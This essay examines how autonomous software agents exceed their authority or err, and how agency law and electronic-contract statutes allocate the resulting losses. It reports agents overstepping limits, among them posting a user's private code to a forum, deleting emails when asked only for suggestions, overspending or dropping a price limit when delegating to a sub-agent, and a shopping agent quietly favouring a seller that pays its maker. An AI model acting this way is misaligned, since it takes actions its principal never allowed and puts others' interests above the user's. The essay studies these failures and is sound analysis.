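# How autonomous software agents come to exceed their authority or make mistakes, and why the law of agency does not settle the problem alone

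## What it means for a software agent to exceed its authority or make a mistake

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for someone by choosing and taking actions. People and firms use agents to book travel, answer customers, write code and buy goods. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. An agent exceeds its authority when it does something its principal did not allow, and it makes a mistake when it acts on a false belief or faulty reasoning. Either failure can happen without the other, and the two have different remedies.

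The term "software agent" is older than the present technology. Nwana (1996), in the survey *Software Agents*, loosely defined an agent as a component that accomplishes tasks for its user, and complained that people were applying the word to almost anything. Nwana thought an ideal agent would work without guidance, cooperate with other agents and learn, but that no agent yet did all three well. Most people now use "agent" to mean a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, points out that these tools let an agent run an online phishing campaign, while a chatbot can only explain how.

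### How an instruction becomes an action

Suppose a firm tells its agent to buy 100 laptops at no more than $1,000 each by the end of the month. The instruction passes through two pieces of software before an order is placed with a supplier.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is a language model, which fundamentally only continues text, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Its output depends on its context window, the text it can process at one time. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) says a harness must have four things: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing; tools that reach the outside world; some management of what enters the context window; and at least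 one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A purchasing agent would work similarly. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and some facts about the computer it runs on, followed by the user's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a search of a supplier's catalogue. If the model requests a search, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user. When the text nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

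Only the harness interacts with the supplier's website, acting on text that the model produces. Unless somebody has also built the price limit into the payment system, "no more than $1,000 each" is a few words in a long prompt, alongside catalogue pages, supplier emails and the record of earlier steps. Those words affect what the model is likely to write next, but they cannot block an order that exceeds the limit.

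### Ability, permission and authority

Three statements about the laptop agent are easy to confuse: that it can place a $115,000 order, that the firm's systems let it place one, and that the firm gave it permission to.

An agent's ability is what its model and tools can do together. Its technical permission is what a computer system lets it do, and its authority is what the principal allowed. Suppose the model can draft a convincing purchase order for any sum. The firm's account with the supplier accepts orders up to $150,000, because a human buyer set that limit two years ago, but the firm allowed the agent only $100,000. Only the $100,000 limit reflects what the firm wants from this purchase, and it may be the only one that no computer checks.

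In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for a body that develops digital identity standards, Bucci and Lu explain why the figures diverge. A credential, such as a password or an access token, may record that a system can perform a class of actions but leave out the purposes and conditions that came with the grant. The supplier account, for example, conveys "may order" without "laptops, this month, $1,000". Bucci and Lu write that systems act to the limits of what they can do where nobody has built in the missing conditions.

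Technical limits also may not cover every tool an agent uses. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections those commands can reach, and the harness adds a description of the sandbox to the prompt. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Bolin points out that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, and a supplier's ordering tool would be one of these. A firm may also approve a purchase that its account then blocks, which is inconvenient but much safer than the agent being able to make a purchase the firm hasn't approved.

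Lawyers have long made the same distinction for people. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that the purposes for which someone may use a delegated power are narrower than the purposes for which they could use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested software agents on this distinction. For each task they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions fell outside what the user had allowed. They left the forbidden actions technically possible, because being able to delete files does not amount to permission to delete them, and judged finishing and overstepping separately. In one task the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent returns with the correct fix, but exceeds its authority by posting some of the user's sensitive code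 on the forum under the user's account. Agents overstepped in some way in 19.2% of all runs.

### The words the law supplies

The law of agency governs when one party's acts on behalf of another are binding on the other party, and what the two owe each other. It developed around people such as employees, brokers and solicitors. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the standard American statement of this law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which usually concerns a principal, an agent and a third party who deals with the agent. In the laptop case, these are the firm, its software and the supplier. This mapping is imperfect because the Restatement, published in 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents.

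Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, expressly or by implication. The firm expressly set a number, a price and a date. By implication, it presumably also let the agent pick a supplier and accept ordinary delivery terms, since buying laptops requires both. Apparent authority is what an outsider may reasonably believe the agent has because of what the principal said or did. If the firm had written to the supplier that its purchasing agent handles all hardware orders, the supplier could reasonably treat a price of $1,150 as agreed, whatever the firm had privately told the agent. A title counts towards apparent authority because the principal conferred it. An agent does not acquire apparent authority merely by announcing that it may spend $115,000, so the consultancy Thoughtworks is a little loose in describing such authority as resting on the agent's title and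 behaviour.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent appoints or starts to carry out part of a task. The sequence from principal to agent to sub-agents is called a delegation chain. Kolt recounts that AutoGPT, an early software agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, could start its own sub-agents.

These terms don't settle exactly where an authority ends. Zhang and colleagues had a human check the verdicts of the AI model that scored their runs. In one of the few cases where the two disagreed, a performer asks the software agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. The software agent sends the dates, but also the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought the additions went beyond an authority to send dates, while the AI model considered them ordinary context. Plenty of real instructions are similarly unclear, and the laptop order, with its round numbers,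 is easier to judge than most.

### Three ways the laptop order can go wrong

In variant A the agent agrees to pay $1,150 for each laptop. The bill comes to $115,000, which is $15,000 over the limit. This is an excess of authority, and it need not involve any mistake. The price and the limit may both have stood correctly in the prompt, and the model's reasoning may simply have put the deadline ahead of the price. (If the reasoning was that the firm would surely not mind, the agent was also wrong about its authority, and A becomes a mixed case.)

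In variant B, the agent misreads the listing and pays $950 each for laptops that cannot run the firm's software. Its "belief" that the laptop had a feature it lacks is shorthand for a false description somewhere in the text that the language model read or produced. The quantity, price and date are all within bounds, and choosing the laptop was part of the agent's job. B is therefore a mistake within the agent's authority, unless the firm had made compatibility a condition. Someone could argue that any sensible reader would have taken compatibility as implied, which would make B look like an excess of authority as well. B could also cost the most. If the supplier will not take the laptops back, the firm has spent $95,000 on machines it cannot use, whereas in A it overspends by $15,000 on machines it can use.

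The supplier in variant B has no reason to notice anything wrong, but in other cases the counterparty can see the mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books a hotel in France and leaves the hotel a note saying that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

In variant C, the agent passes the order to a sub-agent without the price limit, and the sub-agent pays $1,150 each. The invoice is identical to the one in A, but the sub-agent followed its instruction exactly. If the harness started it with only the first agent's text, it had no way to find out about the limit. The purchase still exceeds the authority the firm gave, and the fault lies in the handover. Bucci and Lu describe a general pattern in which the conditions on authority often survive only in part as it moves between systems, so the receiving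 system permits more than the principal intended.

A single act can be both an excess and a mistake. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls it the "errant tool problem" when an agent exceeds a user's wishes, and gives the example of an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The chatbot got the policy wrong and promised something the airline had not agreed to offer. Often the outcome alone is not enough to establish which failure occurred. Desai and Riedl imagine sales software that mistakenly sells a product for half its value. Whether it also exceeded its authority depends on whether the owner had set a minimum price. In a real case they cite from 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a Washington Post columnist a dozen eggs for $31. An observer cannot tell from the price whether the software misread something or went beyond what the columnist wanted.

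Harm is separate from both excess of authority and mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. It exceeds its authority, because she asked only for suggestions, but the deleted messages are promotions and she loses nothing of value. A mistake can also be harmless, as when the misread laptop in variant B turns out to run the software after all. And an agent can hurt the firm without exceeding its authority or making a mistake, for example by buying the right laptops at exactly $1,000 the day before the supplier halves the price.

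### Four changes and four views

Lawyers and engineers point to four changes that may make such acts more likely. Agents have more functions, and one that can negotiate, sign and pay has more ways to overstep than one that can only search. They delegate tasks, and conditions can be lost at each handover. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* warns that delegation also lets later agents treat an earlier fault as fact. Agents learn, so an instruction remembered from an old job can affect a new one after the instruction has expired. They also work in less controlled environments, where websites, documents and other agents may change without notice or be designed to mislead. Nwana listed cooperation and learning as desirable abilities in 1996, so some of this risk comes from abilities that designers wanted agents to have.

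There are roughly four views on what to do, and variant A shows how they differ. Society for Computers and Law's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* poses nearly the same case, an agent that vastly overpays because of a programming error, and asks whether the seller can claim the inflated price or should have realised that something was wrong. Some would let the seller claim it, because whoever uses software is responsible for whatever it does, and the firm would pay the $115,000. Others would apply the law of agency and ask what the firm had allowed and what the supplier could reasonably believe. On some answers, the firm would not have to pay. Kolt thinks those questions are useful but doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties designed for people will restrain software that works at great speed, and so calls for new technical and legal infrastructure as well.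 Bucci and Lu's draft supports a fourth view, that a system should refuse any action it cannot confirm is authorised. The order at $1,150 would then never go through, and there would be no dispute to settle.

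## The view that users are bound by whatever their software does

On this view, a software agent is legally a tool, like a vending machine or a telephone. The user acts through it, so there is no second party whose authority a court would need to examine. In variant A, the laptop firm owes the supplier $115,000 regardless of what it told its software beforehand.

Courts took this position long before software agents existed. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, cite a 1933 American case about a meter that released gas when a customer put in a coin. The court found a contract of sale although no employee took part. In 1971 an English court held that a car park had contracted with a driver when its machine issued him a ticket. Seng and Tan also borrow an example from the Restatement of someone who trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop that collects payment later. The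 owner must pay for the beer, even if the dog goes one day without being told to.

### Reasons to hold the user to the deal

The supplier sees only an order, so if the contract depended on what the firm's prompt allowed, a cautious supplier would have to ask to see the prompt before shipping anything. Seng and Tan expect that, in a dispute, deciding whether a program acted within its authority would mean studying its algorithms. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in the Material World*, preferred an approach based on agency law, but he agreed that businesses need to be confident that the deals their computers make are enforceable.

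A supplier can sue a human buyer who orders without authority, because a person who claims to act for another implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. Seng and Tan doubt that software could make such a promise or that anyone could enforce it. If the firm were not bound by its software agent's order, the supplier might have no one to sue.

Another argument for the tool view is that the user is better placed to prevent the loss. Dahiyat (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, opposes the tool view for advanced software but reports its defenders' argument that full responsibility gives users a strong incentive to choose, operate and monitor their agents carefully. The laptop firm could have lowered the limit on its supplier account from $150,000 to $100,000 in a few minutes, while the supplier could have done nothing comparable. Defenders add that someone who agrees to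 let a program make contracts has also agreed to the consequences, even if they did not want a particular contract.

Around 2000, scholars relied more heavily on the premise that programs obey their instructions. Anthony Bellia argued that bots do only what people program them to do. Margaret Jane Radin thought a computer would not go off on a frolic of its own, the legal phrase for an employee abandoning the employer's business. In 2006, Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared a program to a typewriter. The Restatement is more guarded. Kolt points out that it calls programs instruments of their users only "at present".

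The obedience of programs was always weak support for the tool view, because it can also be a reason to treat them as legal agents. Dahiyat quotes John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that computers follow directions so precisely that they may suit the role of legal agent better than people do. Language models also don't reliably obey, and one can produce an order for $115,000 when its prompt sets a limit of $100,000. The arguments about reliance and incentives are a better defense of the tool view because they don't require programs to be obedient.

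### What the statutes provide

The main American text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, which each state has to enact for itself. Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without any individual reviewing it. The official comments describe such an agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, two of these programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. Contract law normally requires an intention to be bound, and the drafters find that intention in the programming and use of the machine.

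The drafters foresaw something like today's agents. They assumed that a program could work only within its preset programming, but thought it conceivable that programs would one day learn from experience and devise new instructions. They said courts could then interpret the definition to take account of this, but did not suggest what should change as a result.

The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, though some states changed the text. DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) singles out California, which greatly expanded the list of transactions the law does not cover.

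The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to interstate and foreign commerce, including in New York. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. E-SIGN has no test for attribution and no rule on errors, so both questions depend on other law.

Under article 12 of the UN Electronic Communications Convention of 2005, an international business contract can be valid even if no person reviewed each step the automated systems took. Seng and Tan quote the UN secretariat's explanation that a computer-generated message counts as coming from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer operates.

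UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on trade law, deals most directly with unpredictable software. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A court may not deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. If it is unclear who the user is, perhaps because the agent runs on another company's platform, the test in UNCITRAL's guide is who has the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

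The UN General Assembly recommended the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting to all states in December 2024, but a model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a project to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. More than 100 jurisdictions have laws based on or influenced by UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, from 1996.

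None of these texts makes every order final. Attribution identifies the person behind an output, and UNCITRAL treats the legal consequences separately. The laptop firm can accept that the order was its own act and still argue that a mistake releases it from the contract.

### Errors and the law of mistake

UETA gives the most protection to individuals who deal with somebody else's machine. Under section 10, a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A confirmation screen is enough to remove this right, so sellers have a reason to build one. Article 14 of the 2005 convention lets a person withdraw the erroneous part of a message on similar conditions.

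Neither rule helps a firm whose own software makes the error. Nor would they help an employee who types 1,000 into the firm's own purchasing agent, because the rules cover only errors made in dealing with the other side's system. Under UETA, the general law of mistake governs most such cases. The one exception is for parties who have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the supplier had promised to send back any order over $100,000 for confirmation and then skipped that step. If the firm had followed its side of the procedure, and confirmation would have exposed the error, the firm could cancel the order.

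Under the American law of mistake, a party that was wrong about a basic matter can undo a contract if it did not bear the risk of the error and either the other side had reason to know of the error or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law offers a similar rule for software. A supplier could not rely on an order that the buying firm could not reasonably have expected, if the supplier knew or should have known that the firm did not expect it. The rule covers programming errors and outside interference as well as systems that work as designed. It is optional because some of those who prepared the Model Law thought existing law was adequate and worried about interfering with it.

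### Whose knowledge counts when both sides use programs

The law of mistake and article 8 both depend on what the other side knew, a test that is simple enough to apply when the other side is a person. In a Singapore case from 2004, a website offered laser printers for S$66 instead of S$3,854, and its software confirmed the orders within minutes. Seng and Tan use the case to show that automatic confirmations can create contracts. But the court did not enforce these contracts, because the buyers had realised that the price was a mistake.

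*Quoine v B2C2* arose from trades that software made while nobody on either side was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by program. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, and its software began closing out the positions of customers who had traded on credit. It did so by buying ether from B2C2's program at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

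Singapore's Court of Appeal decided for B2C2 in 2020. The programs were deterministic, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote its software until the trades. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, and the majority did not accept that he had done so to exploit other traders' mistakes. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would plainly have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

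The majority's test is hard to apply to a language-model agent. Suppose the laptop firm's agent offers $11,500 for each laptop and the supplier's agent accepts. The engineers who trained the supplier's model have never heard of these laptops, and whoever wrote its instructions knew nothing of this order. A court that looked only for guilty knowledge in one of those people would probably let the supplier keep the money, while Mance's approach would probably release the firm from the contract. Article 8 would probably release it too, if a court held the supplier to what a reasonable business would notice. UNCITRAL considered adding general guidance on a user's state of mind, which might have covered a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges.

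### What the Air Canada tribunal decided

The tool view also succeeded in the well-known case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this for completed travel. Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It awarded about C$650 in damages.

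The Moffatt decision supports this view less than it seems to. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract for the lower fare. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision is good authority that a company cannot avoid liability by blaming its software, but it does not establish that a company must honour every deal its software makes.

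### The laptop order

In variant A, the supplier should win under nearly all of these rules, because a price of $1,150 is not unusual enough to put a seller on notice and the supplier did not know about the firm's private limit. In variant B, the supplier again has no reason to suspect a problem, so the firm must pay $95,000 for laptops it cannot use. The result in B would be different if, for example, the order had named the software the laptops needed to run and the supplier knew they could not run it. Under the tool view, it does not matter whether the software exceeded its authority or made a mistake.

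Variant C looks the same as A from the supplier's side. The sub-agent is another of the firm's tools, and the missing price limit is an internal matter. If a different company ran the sub-agent, the parties could dispute which company was the user, but the firm deployed the first agent and receives the laptops, which suggests that it was the firm. UNCITRAL leaves open any claim the firm has against the software provider. Under the tool view, the firm therefore has to pay the supplier, and would have to recover its money through its contract with the provider or perhaps through product liability.

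### Users who cannot foresee what their software will do

Dahiyat has little objection to holding users responsible for what vending machines and simple shopping programs do. When these go wrong, the cause is often a human error in the programming or settings. Even for shopping programs he would allow exceptions, such as when the programming has a technical error or a third party has interfered. More advanced agents act on their own experience, run on servers outside the user's full control, and deal with systems the user may not know about. Even their programmers cannot predict what they will do in every situation. Dahiyat considers it unrealistic to treat such an agent as a passive tool, and too harsh on the user, particularly if the agent malfunctioned or somebody tampered with it. He would vary the user's responsibility with the autonomy of the software.

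Seng and Tan argue that a program's behaviour remains linked to people even when it is surprising, because humans choose the measure of success that the program pursues. That choice sets the bounds of its behaviour, even if they choose badly. Their example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In a 2016 match it made a move that commentators took for a mistake and later called brilliant, but it was still pursuing the aim its makers had set. The comparison is less convincing for a language-model agent told to buy laptops, because "a good purchase" is a much vaguer aim than winning at Go.

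A better reply is that unpredictability is itself a reason to bind the user. The firm chose to give unpredictable software an account, and it can test the software, cap its spending or buy insurance. UNCITRAL likewise starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the output. If firms could disown any order they had not foreseen, they could cancel only the ones that lost money, and less predictable software would give them more freedom to do so.

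Between two businesses this reply is hard to rebut, except where the seller could see that something was wrong. It is weaker for a shopper who uses an agent that a large company built and controls, because the shopper can do little to test or restrain it. Even for businesses, the incentive to supervise has a limit. A firm that has an employee read every order before it goes out will catch the $1,150 laptops but lose much of the time it bought the agent to save.

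## The view that the law of agency can separate authorised from unauthorised acts

Supporters of agency law think the laptop firm's $1,000 limit should sometimes affect what it owes the supplier, whereas under the tool view it never does. They would treat the software much as courts treat a human buyer, by finding out what the firm allowed and what the supplier could reasonably assume it had allowed. The firm would have to pay if either covered the order, and would owe nothing otherwise.

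Courts have long experience separating authorised from unauthorised acts, because people have always given vague instructions to brokers and employees, who had to use their discretion and often delegated some of the work. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, call the rules between principal and agent inward-looking and the rules on dealings with third parties outward-looking. The outward-looking rules are much easier to apply to a program.

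### Whether a program can be an agent at all

The Restatement's definition of agency is an immediate obstacle to this view. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that carries a duty of loyalty. It arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Under section 1.04, "person" covers individuals, companies, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program can't hold rights, owe obligations or consent.

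DeMott accepts in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that even if a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same position as the owner of a faulty fax machine.

This is plainly the right reading of the Restatement, but it only rules out applying agency law directly. Supporters argue that courts can still apply the rules by analogy, and they can point to how little the law requires of an agent. DeMott explains that a minor with a minimum of physical and mental ability can bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not make for themselves. Courts treat the principal as the party to the contract, so the agent doesn't need to be capable of owing the debt it creates. The example makes the analogy more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a minor is still a person who can consent.

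In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Chopra and White set out to develop a theory of legal agency for programs "with or without legal personality". They start from the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. A court taking this approach could consider what a purchasing program "knew" and whether its order fell within its instructions, without first deciding whether the program could own property or be a defendant. Chopra and White also argue for legal personhood, and Desai and Riedl quote their view that nothing would be gained by withholding it from programs with significant executive power. A court could accept Chopra and White's account of agency without accepting their argument for personhood.

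Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive Automata and the Law*, also relies on the intentional stance, and argues that a program's "beliefs" should matter legally when a user lets the software make choices based on its own knowledge without reviewing those choices. Rules written for humans can then apply to contracts and to wrongs such as negligence, even though the software has no rights or duties of its own.

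Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants, which is a problem if software, like a fax machine, has no beliefs. Sartor's argument fills this gap. A court could say that the laptop agent believed it could spend up to $1,000 per laptop because that figure was in its prompt and guided its searches. A judge who was uncomfortable attributing beliefs to software could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same text, and would usually reach the same answer.

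The approach might also help decide whose knowledge counts when both sides use programs, a problem that *Quoine v B2C2* left behind. DeMott and Tan explain that courts generally treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows in connection with the agent's duties. Suppose the supplier's software had processed the supplier's price list, which showed about $1,000 per laptop, and then accepted an order at $11,500. If the rule extended to software, the supplier would count as knowing both figures, even if no employee had seen the order and no programmer had imagined it.

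### How much an instruction allows

Section 2.02 deals with implied authority. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who, at three in the afternoon, tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the boss stressed the urgency and did not mention price. In their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, the boss sets a limit of $100, and an assistant who spent $150 would have to pay the extra $50 personally.

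Implied authority can extend well beyond the words of an instruction. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 case in which a company authorised an agent to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. The court held that this included authority to deal with the workers' housing and transport.

An agent's authority depends on its reasonable understanding at the moment it acts, since even a detailed instruction leaves some decisions until then. Under section 3.09, authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the laptop agent reads an email saying that the firm has cancelled the expansion the laptops were for, it should stop buying, even though the original instruction is still in its prompt.

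These rules don't help the firm in variant B, where the agent bought unsuitable laptops. According to the Restatement's comments, a principal who grants wide discretion, as the firm did over the choice of laptop, may regret the result but must accept reasonable acts. If the supplier's listing was confusing, the agent had actual authority and the firm owes $95,000. If no careful reader would have made the mistake, the firm could argue that the agent had no reasonable basis for believing the firm wanted this laptop. But the supplier would almost certainly win on apparent authority, because it received an ordinary order at an ordinary price.

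The outcome in B is therefore the same as under the tool view. However, the firm could then try to recover its loss from a careless human broker, who owes it the care and competence that similar brokers normally show, whereas it has no such claim against its own software.

### What the supplier may assume

Apparent authority, under section 2.03, also requires a reasonable belief, but the belief must be the third party's, whereas for actual authority it is the agent's (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). This answers the objection that suppliers would have to ask for the firm's prompt, because a supplier only has to consider what the firm has shown it.

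DeMott discusses two American cases that show the doctrine's limits. In *CSX Transportation v Recovery Express* (2006), Albert Arillotta emailed CSX from an address with Recovery Express's domain name about buying old railcars for scrap. CSX let him take the railcars, and his cheque for $115,757 bounced. Arillotta held no position at Recovery Express, which had let him use its offices and email because its officers had an interest in his business. The court held that Recovery Express did not owe CSX the money. A company email address shows some connection with the company, but if it were enough to authorise any deal, a night watchman could commit the company to the same contracts as its president.

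In *Kidd v Thomas A. Edison* (1917), Edison's company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. It had privately told its agent to make the singers' pay depend on the revenue from each recital, but the agent promised to pay them regardless. The company, as principal, had to keep that promise because unconditional pay was standard in the music business and the singers had no reason to suspect a private restriction.

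If the laptop agent orders through the firm's existing supplier account, variant A resembles *Kidd*. The firm opened the account, left its limit at $150,000 and connected the software to it. A supplier could reasonably believe that an order for $115,000 was authorised, so the firm must pay, as it must under the tool view.

But suppose the agent instead finds a new supplier, emails it from an address at the firm's domain and announces that it may spend $115,000. The firm has done nothing to support this claim except provide the address. If a court followed *CSX*, the firm would probably owe nothing, whereas under the tool view it would owe the full price. The firm would also have a good defence if it had told its usual supplier about the $1,000 limit, or if the price were so high that no sensible seller would believe the firm had agreed to it. (In those two cases the law of mistake might release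 it under the tool view as well.)

Some exceptions protect suppliers further. An agent's own statements can support apparent authority if the principal has made the agent its only point of contact, according to DeMott and Tan. A firm that sends every supplier enquiry to its software could struggle to argue that the new supplier should have asked somebody else. If the agent doesn't reveal that it is acting for anyone, section 2.06 prevents the hidden principal from relying on private limits that an outsider would not expect. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority under section 3.11, so if the firm shuts down its purchasing agent's project without telling the supplier, it may still have to pay for later orders.

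An economic argument supports splitting the risk in this way. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, analyses each source of authority by considering who could have avoided a mistaken contract at the lowest cost. Usually this is the principal, who chooses the agent and sets its limits. In the case of the new supplier, a phone call to the firm would have prevented the mistake.

### Approving an order afterwards

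A firm that isn't bound by an order can still choose to accept it, which chapter 4 of the Restatement calls ratification. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, the principal's later consent has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start, provided the principal knows all the material facts and it is clear what the principal is agreeing to. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The court held that accepting this money did not clearly amount to approving the settlement.

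Consent can also come from conduct, such as keeping the benefits of a deal. Suppose the new supplier delivers the laptops with an invoice for $1,150 each. If the firm's finance director reads the invoice and hands the laptops out to staff, the firm has probably ratified the purchase. It cannot keep the laptops and insist on paying $1,000. Most legal systems reject partial ratification because it would bind the third party to a contract it never agreed to.

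DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. The firm could wait to see whether laptop prices rose, then ratify the order if it had become a bargain. American law limits this advantage by letting the supplier withdraw before the firm ratifies, but English law does not. In Germany, the supplier can demand a decision, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal.

Ratification's knowledge requirement could cause problems for firms whose agents make thousands of small purchases that no employee looks at. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires a conscious decision made with complete knowledge of the relevant events. But a firm may not be able to avoid ratification just by not knowing what its agent did. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company avoided ratification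 because it neither knew about its agent's violations nor had information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A firm that ignored a series of overspending alerts could not claim that it lacked such information.

### Staying within authority when work passes to a sub-agent

Section 8.09 requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. DeMott observes that many agents who overstep are mistaken about their authority, but they still breach the duty. In variant A, a human buyer would be in breach whether they ignored the $1,000 limit or misread it.

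Human agents who exceed their authority can lose their pay, become personally liable for the deal or, in serious cases, face criminal penalties. Desai and Riedl point out that software does not care about such penalties, and Kolt shares this concern. The duty to act within authority therefore cannot deter software, though it can still serve as a standard for judging what the software did.

Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. In variant C, the first agent left out the price limit when it appointed the sub-agent. If the firm installed a harness that routinely starts sub-agents, it presumably allowed the first agent to delegate, but that permission did not extend to dropping the limit.

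Section 3.15 treats the sub-agent as an agent of both the first agent and the firm, which makes its position awkward. It did what the first agent told it to do, but nothing the firm said supported a price of $1,150, and the first agent had no authority to buy at that price and so none to pass on. The purchase was probably unauthorised as far as the firm is concerned. The supplier's claim would then depend on apparent authority, with the same results as in A.

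If a human broker had forgotten to tell a colleague about the limit, the broker would owe the firm the $15,000 overspend. A program has no money, so this rule helps only if the firm can claim from a person or company behind the first agent. If an outside company provides that agent as a service, the analogy suggests treating the company as the broker, although its contract with the firm may set different terms. If the firm runs both programs itself, it has nobody to claim from.

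### Implied authority and value alignment

Desai and Riedl find agency law useful but do not want courts to apply it directly to software. They fear this would encourage companies to blame their programs, as Air Canada did. They instead treat the law as a specification for engineers, with a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

*AI Agents and the Law* starts from the problem, shared by lawyers and programmers, that nobody can write down everything they want. It compares actual authority to the objective that a programmer or user gives a system, and implied authority to value alignment, which means making a system act in line with human values where its objective is incomplete. Companies that build language models generally train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and further training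 makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

The comparison is helpful but loose, because implied authority depends on what a particular principal would want on a particular occasion, while alignment training mostly instils general standards. A perfectly harmless model could still misjudge whether this firm would rather miss its deadline or pay $1,150. Desai and Riedl partly address this by proposing that an agent explain its plan before taking any step it can't reverse, so that the user can add a price limit or correct a misunderstanding. They caution that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

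Desai and Riedl find computer science weaker on loyalty. Suppose a user asks for a phonograph costing less than $450. The agent buys one for $350 from a seller that pays the agent's maker a commission, although another seller has the identical model for $300. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may be pleased with it, but a human agent who did this secretly would have breached the duty of loyalty. OpenAI's rules for its models, as published in February 2025, placed the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's. Desai and Riedl conclude that a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers would, in the legal sense, be working for the company that deployed it.

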